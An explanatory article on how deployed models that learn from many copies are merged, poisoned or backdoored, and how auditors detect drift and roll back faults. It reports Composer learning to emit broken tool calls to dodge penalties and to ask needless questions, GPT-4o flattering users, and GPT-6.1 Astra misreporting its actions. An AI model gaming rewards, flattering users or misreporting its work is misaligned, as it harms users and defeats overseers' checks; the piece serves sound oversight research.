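# Auditing and Rolling Back Deployed AI Models That Merge Learning from Many Copies

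## How do many copies of a deployed model come to share what they learn?

A deployed AI model is one that people use, such as a chatbot, the word predictor in a phone keyboard, or a robot's control software. It usually runs as many copies at once, each with its own users and experiences. In most products the copies don't learn from these experiences, but in some they do, and the developer combines what dozens or millions of copies have learned into one shared model, which then replaces the old one everywhere.

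Merging is attractive because a fix found on one robot can improve all the others, but bad lessons spread the same way. Someone overseeing such a system, inside or outside the company, may need to notice that the model has changed, find the user or copy responsible, remove that influence and check that it is gone. The difficulty depends a good deal on how the developer merged the learning.

### Weights, fine-tuning and checkpoints

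A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to make the output a little better. The model's knowledge is spread across all the weights, so a single fact usually isn't stored in one place. New training can therefore overwrite old knowledge, sometimes suddenly and completely. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a magazine explainer from early 2026, describes it as no less of a problem in large language models than it was in toy networks 35 years ago.

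Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. It starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of all the model's weights at one moment. Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, built its Composer 2.5 model by fine-tuning a checkpoint of Kimi K2.5 that the Chinese lab Moonshot had released openly. A developer who keeps old checkpoints can also go back to one. A cheaper kind of fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer can later detach. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for amending a recipe but not for turning the book into a manual on another subject.

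### Federated averaging

Phones hold a lot of text that would be useful for training a keyboard model, but much of it is private. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed leaving the text on the phones and training the model there, an approach they named federated learning. Their algorithm is called federated averaging. A decade later, Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026) describe essentially the same procedure in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*.

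It goes like this. A server holds the shared weights, w. It picks a random group of phones and sends w to each. Every phone trains on its own data for a few passes and ends up with slightly different weights, wₖ for phone number k. It sends these back, or it sends the difference wₖ − w, which carries the same information and is the phone's update. The server then takes an average in which phones with more data count for more:

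new w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here nₖ is the number of training examples on phone k, and n is the total across all the phones in that round. The new w goes out to the next group of phones and the loop repeats, often for thousands of rounds.

If each phone takes only one training step on all its data before reporting back, the average is exactly the same as one step on everyone's data combined. That equivalence fails when phones take many steps, but McMahan and colleagues accepted this because communication was the main constraint. Phones upload slowly, and they train only while charging and on Wi-Fi. The extra local training cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments.

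Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't always produce a useful network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognising networks, each on its own 600 images. When the two started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they started from the same random weights, the average did markedly better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging avoids the problem of different starting weights by sending every copy the same weights, w, at the start of each round.

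McMahan and colleagues wrote in the 2016 paper that the server has no reason to store an update after applying it, and that the algorithm doesn't need to know who sent it. This is good for privacy, but it also means that a system built as the paper describes discards most of the information an investigator would later ask for.

Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, is a large-scale example of this. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* reports that by early 2024 federated learning had become the default way to train the keyboard's language models on user data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one Japanese model that was trained over 38 days in 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones in each round. In total, 8.5 million phones made close to 20 million separate contributions to this one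 small model.

The same paper reports that Google has replaced this design with one in which the phones no longer do the training. Instead, they encrypt their training data and upload it to servers, which train the model inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading their contents. Google collected 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model in about six days. An English model took three weeks to train, compared with two months for its predecessor, and did about as well on measures such as typing speed in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. These models are small, with at most 10 million parameters (also called weights).

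The best-known example of federated learning, then, no longer keeps the data on the phone. Daly and colleagues still call it federated learning, using a definition Google researchers published in 2024 that is based on who controls the data rather than where the computing happens. The change helps overseers because outsiders can now inspect the training program in a public log. It also limits them, because the training data is readable only inside the sealed hardware, and only until the decryption keys expire, after 30 days in the paper's example.

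Apple also uses federated learning, for Siri's speech recognition and its QuickType keyboard, and so do groups of hospitals and banks that want a joint model without sharing their records with each other.

### Three copies and one number

Even a model with a single weight shows why merged learning is hard to separate afterwards. The weight, w, starts at 0, and three copies train it. The data that copies A and B see pull w toward 0. Copy C does a different job, and its data pull w toward 12. In every round, each copy sends an update equal to half the distance from the current w to its target. The copies have equal amounts of data, so the server adds the plain average of the three updates to w.

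| Round | w before | A's update | B's update | C's update | Average | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The first round is easy to account for. A and B sent nothing and C sent 6, so C caused the whole move from 0 to 2.

In the second round A and B each send −1, although nothing has changed for their users or in their data. C's first update moved the shared weight w to 2, and A and B are pulling it back toward 0. If C had never taken part, w would still be 0 and both would have sent 0 again. A log entry that reads "A sent −1" is therefore accurate, but it doesn't show that C's update caused A to send it. From this round on, every update depends on all the earlier ones.

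If the process continues, w approaches 4, the average of the three targets. At that point A and B each send −2, C sends 4, and the updates cancel. The shared model stops changing even though C keeps sending 4, so anyone who watched only the merged weight would conclude that nothing was happening.

Real networks have millions of weights or more, so they can serve different users differently, while this toy model can only compromise between them. The entanglement remains, because after the first round each copy trains from a starting point that the others helped to make. C is not an odd case either. McMahan and colleagues treated the fact that no single user's data resemble the population's as a defining feature of their setting.

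### Training on pooled feedback

In the second route, the copies send records of what happened to the developer, who does all the training in one place instead of on each copy. For a chatbot or a coding assistant, the records are conversations and signs of whether the user was satisfied. The developer turns them into scores, adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, tests the result and ships it as the next checkpoint. The copies then generate new records with the new weights. This cycle is called continual fine-tuning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor has shipped new checkpoints of Composer as often as every five hours.

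The loop is clearest in robots, because their developers publish more about how it works. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used one model to control 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries, mixing cocktails and brewing Gongfu tea. According to the manufacturer AGIBOT's own account, also titled *Learning while Deploying* (2026), each robot uploads its attempts to a common store, including failures and moments when a human took over. A central program trains the model on a mixture of these and older recordings, and periodically sends the updated model back to the fleet. The shared model reached an average success rate of 95% across the eight tasks, typically after a few hours of practice in the real world.

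*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger fleet, in which up to 96 robots practised the same task together. The success rate for packing phones into boxes rose from 79.2% to 98.3% on robots that had supplied no training data. People still marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene afterwards.

The method behind that gain makes it hard to say which robot taught the model a behaviour. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar stretches, typically keeps the ten closest matches, and makes the training program draw on those more often. The model never imitates the failed attempt, but the failure determines which successes it imitates more, and those may have come from other robots. The resulting behaviour can therefore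 depend partly on a robot whose actions never entered the training data.

The shared store also keeps only the most recent successes, dropping older ones as new ones arrive. Because the robots update at different moments, two of them may be running different versions of the model at the same time.

With pooled feedback, unlike the 2016 form of federated learning, the developer has held the raw records at some point and can keep them, which helps an overseer. The entanglement is no milder, though, because users react to what the current model does, and the current model is the product of everyone's earlier feedback. If C's users had pushed a coding assistant into an annoying habit, the next batch would include complaints about it from A's and B's users, which would correspond to the two −1s.

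### Merging finished models

Sometimes the contributors never train together at all. Each takes the same base model, fine-tunes it separately and hands over the result, and someone combines the finished models by arithmetic on their weights. The usual way to write this uses task vectors. If w₀ is the base model and wᵢ is the model that contributor i fine-tuned from it, then the task vector is the difference:

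τᵢ = wᵢ − w₀

The merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of these differences:

merged w = w₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ · τᵢ

Whoever does the merging chooses the numbers λᵢ. A larger λᵢ gives that contribution more weight, and a λᵢ of zero leaves it out. The shared base matters because, as the digit experiment suggests, networks trained from different random initializations tend not to average well.

A single round of federated averaging is a merge under this formula, with the current shared model as the base and each contributor's share of the data as its λ. In the first round of the three-copy example, the base is 0, the task vectors are 0, 0 and 6, and every λ is one third, which gives 2.

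A one-off merge, by contrast, has no further rounds. Each contributor finished without seeing the others' work, so no task vector contains a reaction to another. That makes the merged weights much easier to account for, provided somebody kept the base model, the task vectors and the λs. The merged model's behaviour is harder to account for, because a network's output is not a simple sum of its weights. Two harmless task vectors can in principle add up to a model that does something neither of the original fine-tuned models did.

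Merging is attractive when there is too much data to move easily. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied robot fleets, which collect far more sensor data than they can easily store or transmit, and combined the robots' separately trained control models instead of pooling their data. Developers can also fine-tune the merged model and merge again, which leads to the same reactions to reactions as in round two of the example.

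Copies can share lessons in a fourth way, without changing the weights, by writing notes in a common text memory that the other copies read.

### When a contribution is hostile

All of these routes take in material from outside the developer's control, and some contributors may mean harm. Poisoning is deliberately supplying contributions that give the shared model unwanted behaviour. With pooled feedback, an attacker may need only many accounts and a lot of insincere approval. Transformer remarks that if a chatbot updated on every piece of user feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist.

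A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Imagine a coding model that writes sound programs for everyone until a certain odd phrase turns up in a file, and then inserts a security hole. Ordinary tests would miss it, since ordinary tests don't contain the phrase. (The one-number model is too simple to hide a backdoor. It has no inputs.)

Averaging dilutes each contributor's update but doesn't reliably limit its effect. In the three-copy example, an update of 6 moves w by 2. With 6,500 equal contributors, the same move would take an update of 13,000, which someone could send because the formula doesn't limit the size of updates. McMahan and colleagues explicitly leave corrupted updates outside the scope of their paper. A server can cap the size of each update, as Google did from 2020 for a Spanish keyboard model to stop it from memorising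 what people typed. A cap also limits how far any one phone can move the result, but an attacker with many phones can still get around it.

Hostile and unusual contributions can look identical. Suppose copy C in the example were an attacker sending 6, then 5, then 4.5. An honest copy with a different job would send the same numbers. A filter that discards contributions unlike the majority's would stop the attacker, but it would also stop the model from learning the honest copy's job, which may have been the reason for pooling experience.

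### How common this is in late 2026

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever described a far more ambitious version of the idea in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and runs the company Safe Superintelligence, argued that a very capable AI would be like a "superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error after deployment, rather than arriving with every job already learned, as people wrongly imagine.

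Patel went further, arguing that if copies of one model each learn a different job and the developer keeps "amalgamating their learnings", that model ends up able to do every job in the economy, which no human can match because humans cannot merge their minds. Patel presented this as Sutskever's own vision. Sutskever had agreed with the part about learning on the job and did not dispute the rest, but Sutskever's reply was about how fast the economy might grow and did not address how the merging would work. The idea of pooling what copies learn is therefore more Patel's than Sutskever's, though it is often attributed to Sutskever along with the idea of learning on the job.

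The nearest thing so far to a model whose copies learn "every job in the economy" is probably AGIBOT's 16 robots, which learned different jobs and fed what they learned into one model. That is still a long way off, since the robots learned eight manipulation tasks over a matter of hours in a research project. Among products with many users, Gboard trains on contributions from millions of people, but its models are small and predict and correct text. Composer is the clear case of a large language model whose weights have been updated from day to day using its users' reactions. SpaceX has since renamed Cursor, the coding tool from Composer's maker, Grok Build (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*).

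Most other AI products still run on frozen weights. An early 2026 note from the analyst firm S&P Global found that most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights while in use, despite a common belief that they do. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Microsoft, March 2026) likewise described offline training as the normal way to improve a language model, which leaves the experience from deployment unused. In *Model IDs and versioning*, which covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic promises customers that it never changes the weights behind an existing model name and that any updated version gets a new name. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up stored notes.

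The reluctance has technical reasons as well as commercial ones. Catastrophic forgetting is unsolved, so frequent updates can degrade abilities the developer paid a great deal to train. Public feedback is noisy even when nobody is trying to poison it. Developers also run safety tests on one particular set of weights, and Transformer reported that the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that those tests may no longer be valid for a model that has kept learning since.

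Even if a model's weights are frozen during deployment, its developer may collect user feedback for months and train the next release on it. The merging then happens a few times a year, and each update has a new version number and includes months of contributions.

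## What has gone wrong when models learned from their users?

Two companies have published detailed accounts of faults in models that learned from their users. Cursor described two unwanted behaviors that its coding model Composer learned during continual fine-tuning. OpenAI explained why a ChatGPT update flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

Both companies used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores called rewards. The developer writes rules that turn users' clicks, edits and complaints into rewards, and much of the trouble in both cases came from those rules.

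### Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor first tried the approach on Tab, a smaller model that guesses a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers give a clear verdict on each suggestion by accepting it or not. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

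0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only when p is above 25%, so a model trained on it should make no suggestion when its guess has less than a one-in-four chance of being accepted. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the gain came from showing fewer bad suggestions.

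Composer carries out whole tasks, which makes its work harder to score. In the loop that Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026, software in the editor records how users respond to what Composer does. Each cycle draws its rewards from billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Cursor releases the new checkpoint if tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, show that nothing has become significantly worse.

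Cursor keeps the cycle to five hours because the mathematics of this kind of training assumes that the model being adjusted is the one that produced the scored behaviour. After each update, the old records come from a slightly different model, so Cursor wants fresh ones. The release check has to fit into the same five hours.

Only some users supply the data. Cursor may train on the code and prompts of people who have turned off Privacy Mode, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. A team whose code never enters training can therefore still be using a model shaped by other people's reactions.

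Outsiders know little about how Cursor scores those reactions. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, said that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with the output, but he would not describe the reward used to train the model. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, said that in a simulation the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the program can compare the attempts. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt, and the user receives the result even if it is bad. Cursor needs such large batches because a single interaction provides very little information.

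Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of users at the same time. For Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to know how reliable the two smaller figures are.

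Cursor's model Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and sometimes it writes an invalid call. Cursor's training program originally discarded those examples, so an invalid call could never receive a bad score, while a real attempt at a hard task often did. Composer learned to produce broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail.

The model had never been rewarded for a broken call. Broken calls likely became more common because training kept lowering the probability of failed attempts. The probabilities of all the model's possible actions add up to one, so this would have raised the probability of actions that were not penalized, including broken calls. A search of the training data would not have found any broken calls, because the program had discarded them. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping these examples and scoring them as failures.

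The other, subtler habit was asking too many clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so a bad edit could lower its reward, while a question to the user could not. Cursor wanted some questions, because requests are often ambiguous, but nothing in its reward function kept Composer from asking too many. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Tab's simplified rule also gives zero for doing nothing, but that silence is intended and barely inconveniences the programmer, whereas an unnecessary question from Composer wastes the time of someone who asked for a change.

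Cursor says it caught this through monitoring, and its post includes a chart of how often Composer made edits. That rate was a better measure of the problem than the share of edits that survive, which may well rise when a model avoids risky edits. Cursor then changed the reward function until the rate of editing stabilised.

Jackson and colleagues don't mention a rollback in either case. They describe changing the reward, so further training presumably had to remove the fault from the same weights. They don't report how many checkpoints had either fault, how long users were exposed to it or how Cursor first noticed the broken calls.

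In their post, they are fairly optimistic about reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the developer wanted. They argue that real users are harder to satisfy than a benchmark, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. As they say themselves, this depends on the reward capturing what users really want. At OpenAI a year earlier, users had approved of the behaviour that turned out to be the problem.

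### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI updated the model every few months rather than every few hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update typically combined many adjustments that staff had tested separately. The April update changed the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and one of these changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

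The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Staff called it HH, according to a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). It stood out from a handful of candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return the next day.

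Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said this one's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users by flattering or agreeing with them, although its published guidelines for the model discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over a few people's impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

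Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be accurate if the formal review never included that discussion, but the employees' account makes the decision to launch harder to excuse.

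The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints started at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This softened the behaviour without changing the model's weights. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI started a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

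OpenAI's explanation changed somewhat within the week. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it gave an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably contributed, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Employees gave the New York Times a simpler explanation, that the company had put too much weight on conversations users liked.

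Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a frank one, while user approval scores it 0.4 above. If approval makes up a share x of the total reward, flattery comes out ahead when

0.4x − 0.2(1 − x) > 0

which means when x is more than one third. Now suppose three separate changes each raise x by 12 percentage points, starting from zero. Any one of them leaves x at 12%, and any two at 24%, so frank answers still win. All three together bring it to 36%, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Tests of each change alone would find nothing wrong, and afterwards each of the three would have an equal claim to be the cause.

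Neither of OpenAI's posts reports retraining the model with one change left out, which would be the direct way to separate the effects of the changes. The company's explanation is plausible, and the interviews support part of it, but it is still a judgement about what probably happened.

The rollback removed the April update but not the sycophancy, because OpenAI restored a March release, known as GG, that was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August.

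A rollback also can't undo what a model has already told people. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. HH can't account for all of these cases, because it was fully live for only a few days. But given these harms, it matters that the company restored a model with a milder form of the same problem.

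OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, which it had failed to do properly in April.

### Looking for a rule instead of a culprit

As far as the published accounts show, no hostile user caused these faults. Cursor's scoring rule applied to everyone's sessions, so deleting any one person's data would have left the incentive in place. ChatGPT's users honestly approved of answers they liked. An overseer who searched only for hostile users would probably have found nothing in either case.

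OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the clearest example of a search for the cause of a model's unexpected behavior. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. This habit didn't come from user feedback, but OpenAI published more of its investigation than it or Cursor had before.

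The first clue was that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then took answers that the model had produced for the same tasks during training, and compared the scores of those with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

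The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions also rose during training by nearly the same proportion when the model wasn't using it. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, and described a loop in which developers reuse a model's own answers as training examples. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool telling the model not to mention the creatures.

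In all three cases, the company that trained the model also diagnosed the problem. Reporters tested part of OpenAI's account of the flattery by talking to its staff. Nobody outside Cursor has published a similar check on Composer.

The second half of 2026 has brought no equally well-documented case of a model learning a fault from its users. The closest comparison is OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become worse on deception and on asking for permission. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The report doesn't link the regression to user feedback. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had gone ahead with a launch despite its testers' doubts.

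Data from Cursor's users has also gone into a larger model, Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division and announced in July 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14 (Cursor, 2026). Grok 4.5 learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with coding agents. If it learned a bad behavior from those records, an investigator would have to search much more data than the few hours of use behind a single Composer update.

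## How can an auditor notice that a model which keeps learning has changed?

Cursor noticed that Composer was asking needless questions by monitoring the model in use. OpenAI's April 2025 update passed the company's tests because none of them measured flattery. Both companies were watching their own models. An outside auditor usually tests one checkpoint and reports on it, but a model that learns from use may have been updated many times by the time anyone reads the report.

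### How an evaluation expires

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, explains the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, has only a limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. These findings hold until the next release if CodeBot's weights stay frozen, but if the weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, the findings soon no longer describe the model in use.

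A model can become less safe without an attack. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons, and CodeBot picks up exploitation techniques from them. Other users object to its refusals, often legitimately, so a model that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less. Continued learning also changes the weights that hold its safety training, so forgetting can affect refusals as well as facts.

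The essay, published in January 2026, described continual learning at scale as still some way off for the most advanced models. In March, Cursor published its account of Composer's five-hour cycle. Unlike CodeBot, Composer changes in discrete steps, so there is always a definite set of weights to test. But if an outside evaluation took two weeks, its results would describe a model up to 67 checkpoints old.

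### Following the trajectory

Testing a learning system after every change would be ideal, but Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and separately to each user. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, they propose instead evaluating the trajectory, the path a system's behaviour takes as it learns.

The variable z stands for everything a system carries over from its past, including its weights and any stored notes. The system's answer to an input x is a random draw from a distribution p(· | z, x). A test result stays valid for a frozen system because z never changes, but in a learning system z changes with experience, so the same question can get a different answer next week. Because z is far too large to interpret directly, evaluators would measure a simpler "behavioural profile" of what the system can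 do and what it tends to do.

The main tool would be a sandbox, an isolated environment in which evaluators let a copy of the system learn. The copy would learn from scripted sessions, simulated users who react to its answers, or tasks it picks for itself. At regular intervals, evaluators would pause the learning, run ordinary tests and record the copy's profile. Many runs would show which kinds of behaviour the system can drift into and how easily an attacker could push it there. Evaluators would also use the records to train a monitor that forecasts the system's profile from its current state and upcoming inputs.

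Part of this is easier for a merged model, because all the copies share one set of weights. An auditor has one trajectory to follow instead of one per user, and could conceivably test every checkpoint. But the sandbox is harder to build, because a realistic run needs many simulated users who contribute at once and react to each other's effects on the model, as copies A and B did in the three-copy example.

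Pacchiardi and colleagues see two obstacles that might defeat the plan. The first is chaos, which is why weather forecasts fail beyond a couple of weeks. If each update doubled the difference between two nearly identical models, the difference would be a million times larger after 20 updates, or about four days at Composer's fastest pace. Auditors could not rule out chaos with any number of well-behaved runs, although a single pair of diverging runs would demonstrate it. The second obstacle is that a learning system may have several attractors, stable patterns of behaviour that it settles into depending on where it starts. Every sandbox run could end in a harmless attractor even if a rare sequence of inputs would lead to a harmful one.

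They reply that nobody knows how severe these obstacles are in real systems, and that the way to find out is to build sandboxes for today's systems. That is reasonable, but trajectory evaluation is still a research programme. The paper contains no experiment, and the forecasting example it cites concerns a language model's behaviour as evidence builds up in its context while its weights stay fixed. For now, an auditor has to work with tests of individual checkpoints.

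### How many tests a clean result needs

The simplest method is to run a fixed set of test questions on every checkpoint and compare the scores. This detects common faults well but rare ones poorly.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its answers. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the auditor needs this chance to be at most 5%:

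(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that gives 29,956 tests without a single failure. A thousand clean tests would be weak evidence, since a model with that fault rate passes all of them about 90% of the time. Even this low rate would mean 40,000 failures a day at the volume of Cursor's Tab.

The tests also have to be independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of a hundred questions are much closer to a hundred independent tests than to 30,000. Running 6,000 questions on each of five successive checkpoints comes close to 30,000 independent tests only if the questions are new each time and the fault being tested for persists through all five checkpoints.

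Fixed questions make small changes easier to see. Suppose an auditor puts the same 10,000 questions to two checkpoints. The newer one fails 30 that the older one passed, and passes 10 that the older one failed. The overall score has fallen by only 0.2 percentage points. But if the model hadn't changed, each of those 40 switches would be equally likely to go either way, and 30 or more would be new failures only about once in 900 comparisons.

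If an auditor draws separate random questions for each checkpoint, detecting a change in a rare fault takes a very large number of tests. For an 80% chance of noticing that a fault's rate has doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about 235,000 tests per checkpoint. A new checkpoint every five hours makes about 34 a week, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would go off once or twice a week even if nothing were wrong.

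None of this arithmetic covers a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three particular words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion such sequences, so a billion random ones would have only a 0.1% chance of including the right one. The 30,000 clean tests would still be accurate about ordinary use, but they don't measure the risk from an attacker who knows the phrase and can use it every time.

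### Drift that passes every check

A developer could set a limit on how much the model may change before a full evaluation is required, rather than re-testing everything at each update. Oxford AIGI suggests such limits, along with evaluations with a stated period of validity, but notes that neither is mature yet.

A limit on how much each update may change a model can miss gradual change if it compares each checkpoint only with its predecessor. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and a rule blocks any update that lowers this rate by more than one percentage point. If every update lowers it by 0.2 points, every update passes, but after 100 updates, or three weeks at Composer's fastest pace, the model refuses only 75%. Also comparing each checkpoint with the last one that had a full evaluation would trigger a re-evaluation at the sixth update, when the total drop reaches 1.2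 points.

A model can forget most of its earlier answers even when every update meets a limit meant to prevent forgetting. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught language models a new task while adjusting each update so that, by a local estimate, it would not increase the models' error on a sample of old material. All 8,192 updates met this limit, but Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, reproduced only about 4% of the old answers it had got right before training.

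The reason is partly geometrical. If someone near a flagpole always steps at a right angle to the direction of the pole, each step seems to leave the distance unchanged when judged by direction alone, but it actually takes them slightly further away. If every step is a tenth as long as the current distance, the squared distance grows by 1% per step. After 128 steps, the length of each of these training runs, the squared distance is 3.6 times as large as at the start. Ma and colleagues construct a mathematical example of this kind, and add that the estimate also goes wrong when it is out of date or when the sample differs from the material that matters.

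The 4% comes from only 23 questions, and the limit was meant to prevent forgetting, not to help an auditor detect it. Still, the study gives a good reason to test behaviour directly, and to do so during training as well as at the end. One version of the training had only 29.89% of the old answers intact after 16 updates but 97.83% at the end, so someone who tested only the final checkpoint would have missed the drop. On two other sets of questions, with stricter scoring, the same version kept only 54.58%.

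Limiting the model's distance from the original also has a drawback, because the model is supposed to learn and that distance will grow even if all goes well. It makes more sense to limit changes in behaviour that should stay the same, such as refusals, than to limit how far the weights move overall.

### Looking for changes nobody thought to test

Test questions can reveal only the faults that their writers had in mind. Model diffing compares two models, such as yesterday's checkpoint and today's, to find whatever differs.

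The easiest way to compare two models is to give them the same prompts and have another language model describe how their answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared this with a more elaborate method that also works from the models' answers, and found the two about equally useful. Both methods detected that a Qwen model had learned to give harmful advice. They also found undocumented differences between the preview and stable releases of one of Google's Gemini models, a task close to auditing successive checkpoints. But both missed that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman, and reported side effects of the training instead.

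A change can also be too slight to show in the model's answers. A language model scores every possible next token before it chooses one, and *Diff Mining* (2026) compares those scores between two models. It lists the tokens that appear most often among the largest changes. These tokens can be clues to what the training was about, even when the text the models are processing is unrelated to it.

Other methods compare activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested a very simple one on 33 deliberately altered models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each model and its original, took the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens, and averaged the differences:

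δ = average of (activation in the altered model − activation in the original)

They then translated δ into the tokens it most resembles. They also added a multiple of δ to the altered model's activations while it wrote, which exaggerates the effects of its training. One model had trained only on number sequences known to instil a love of cats. Its δ translated into tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when they added δ, a request for a joke about a barista produced "cozy cat coffee".

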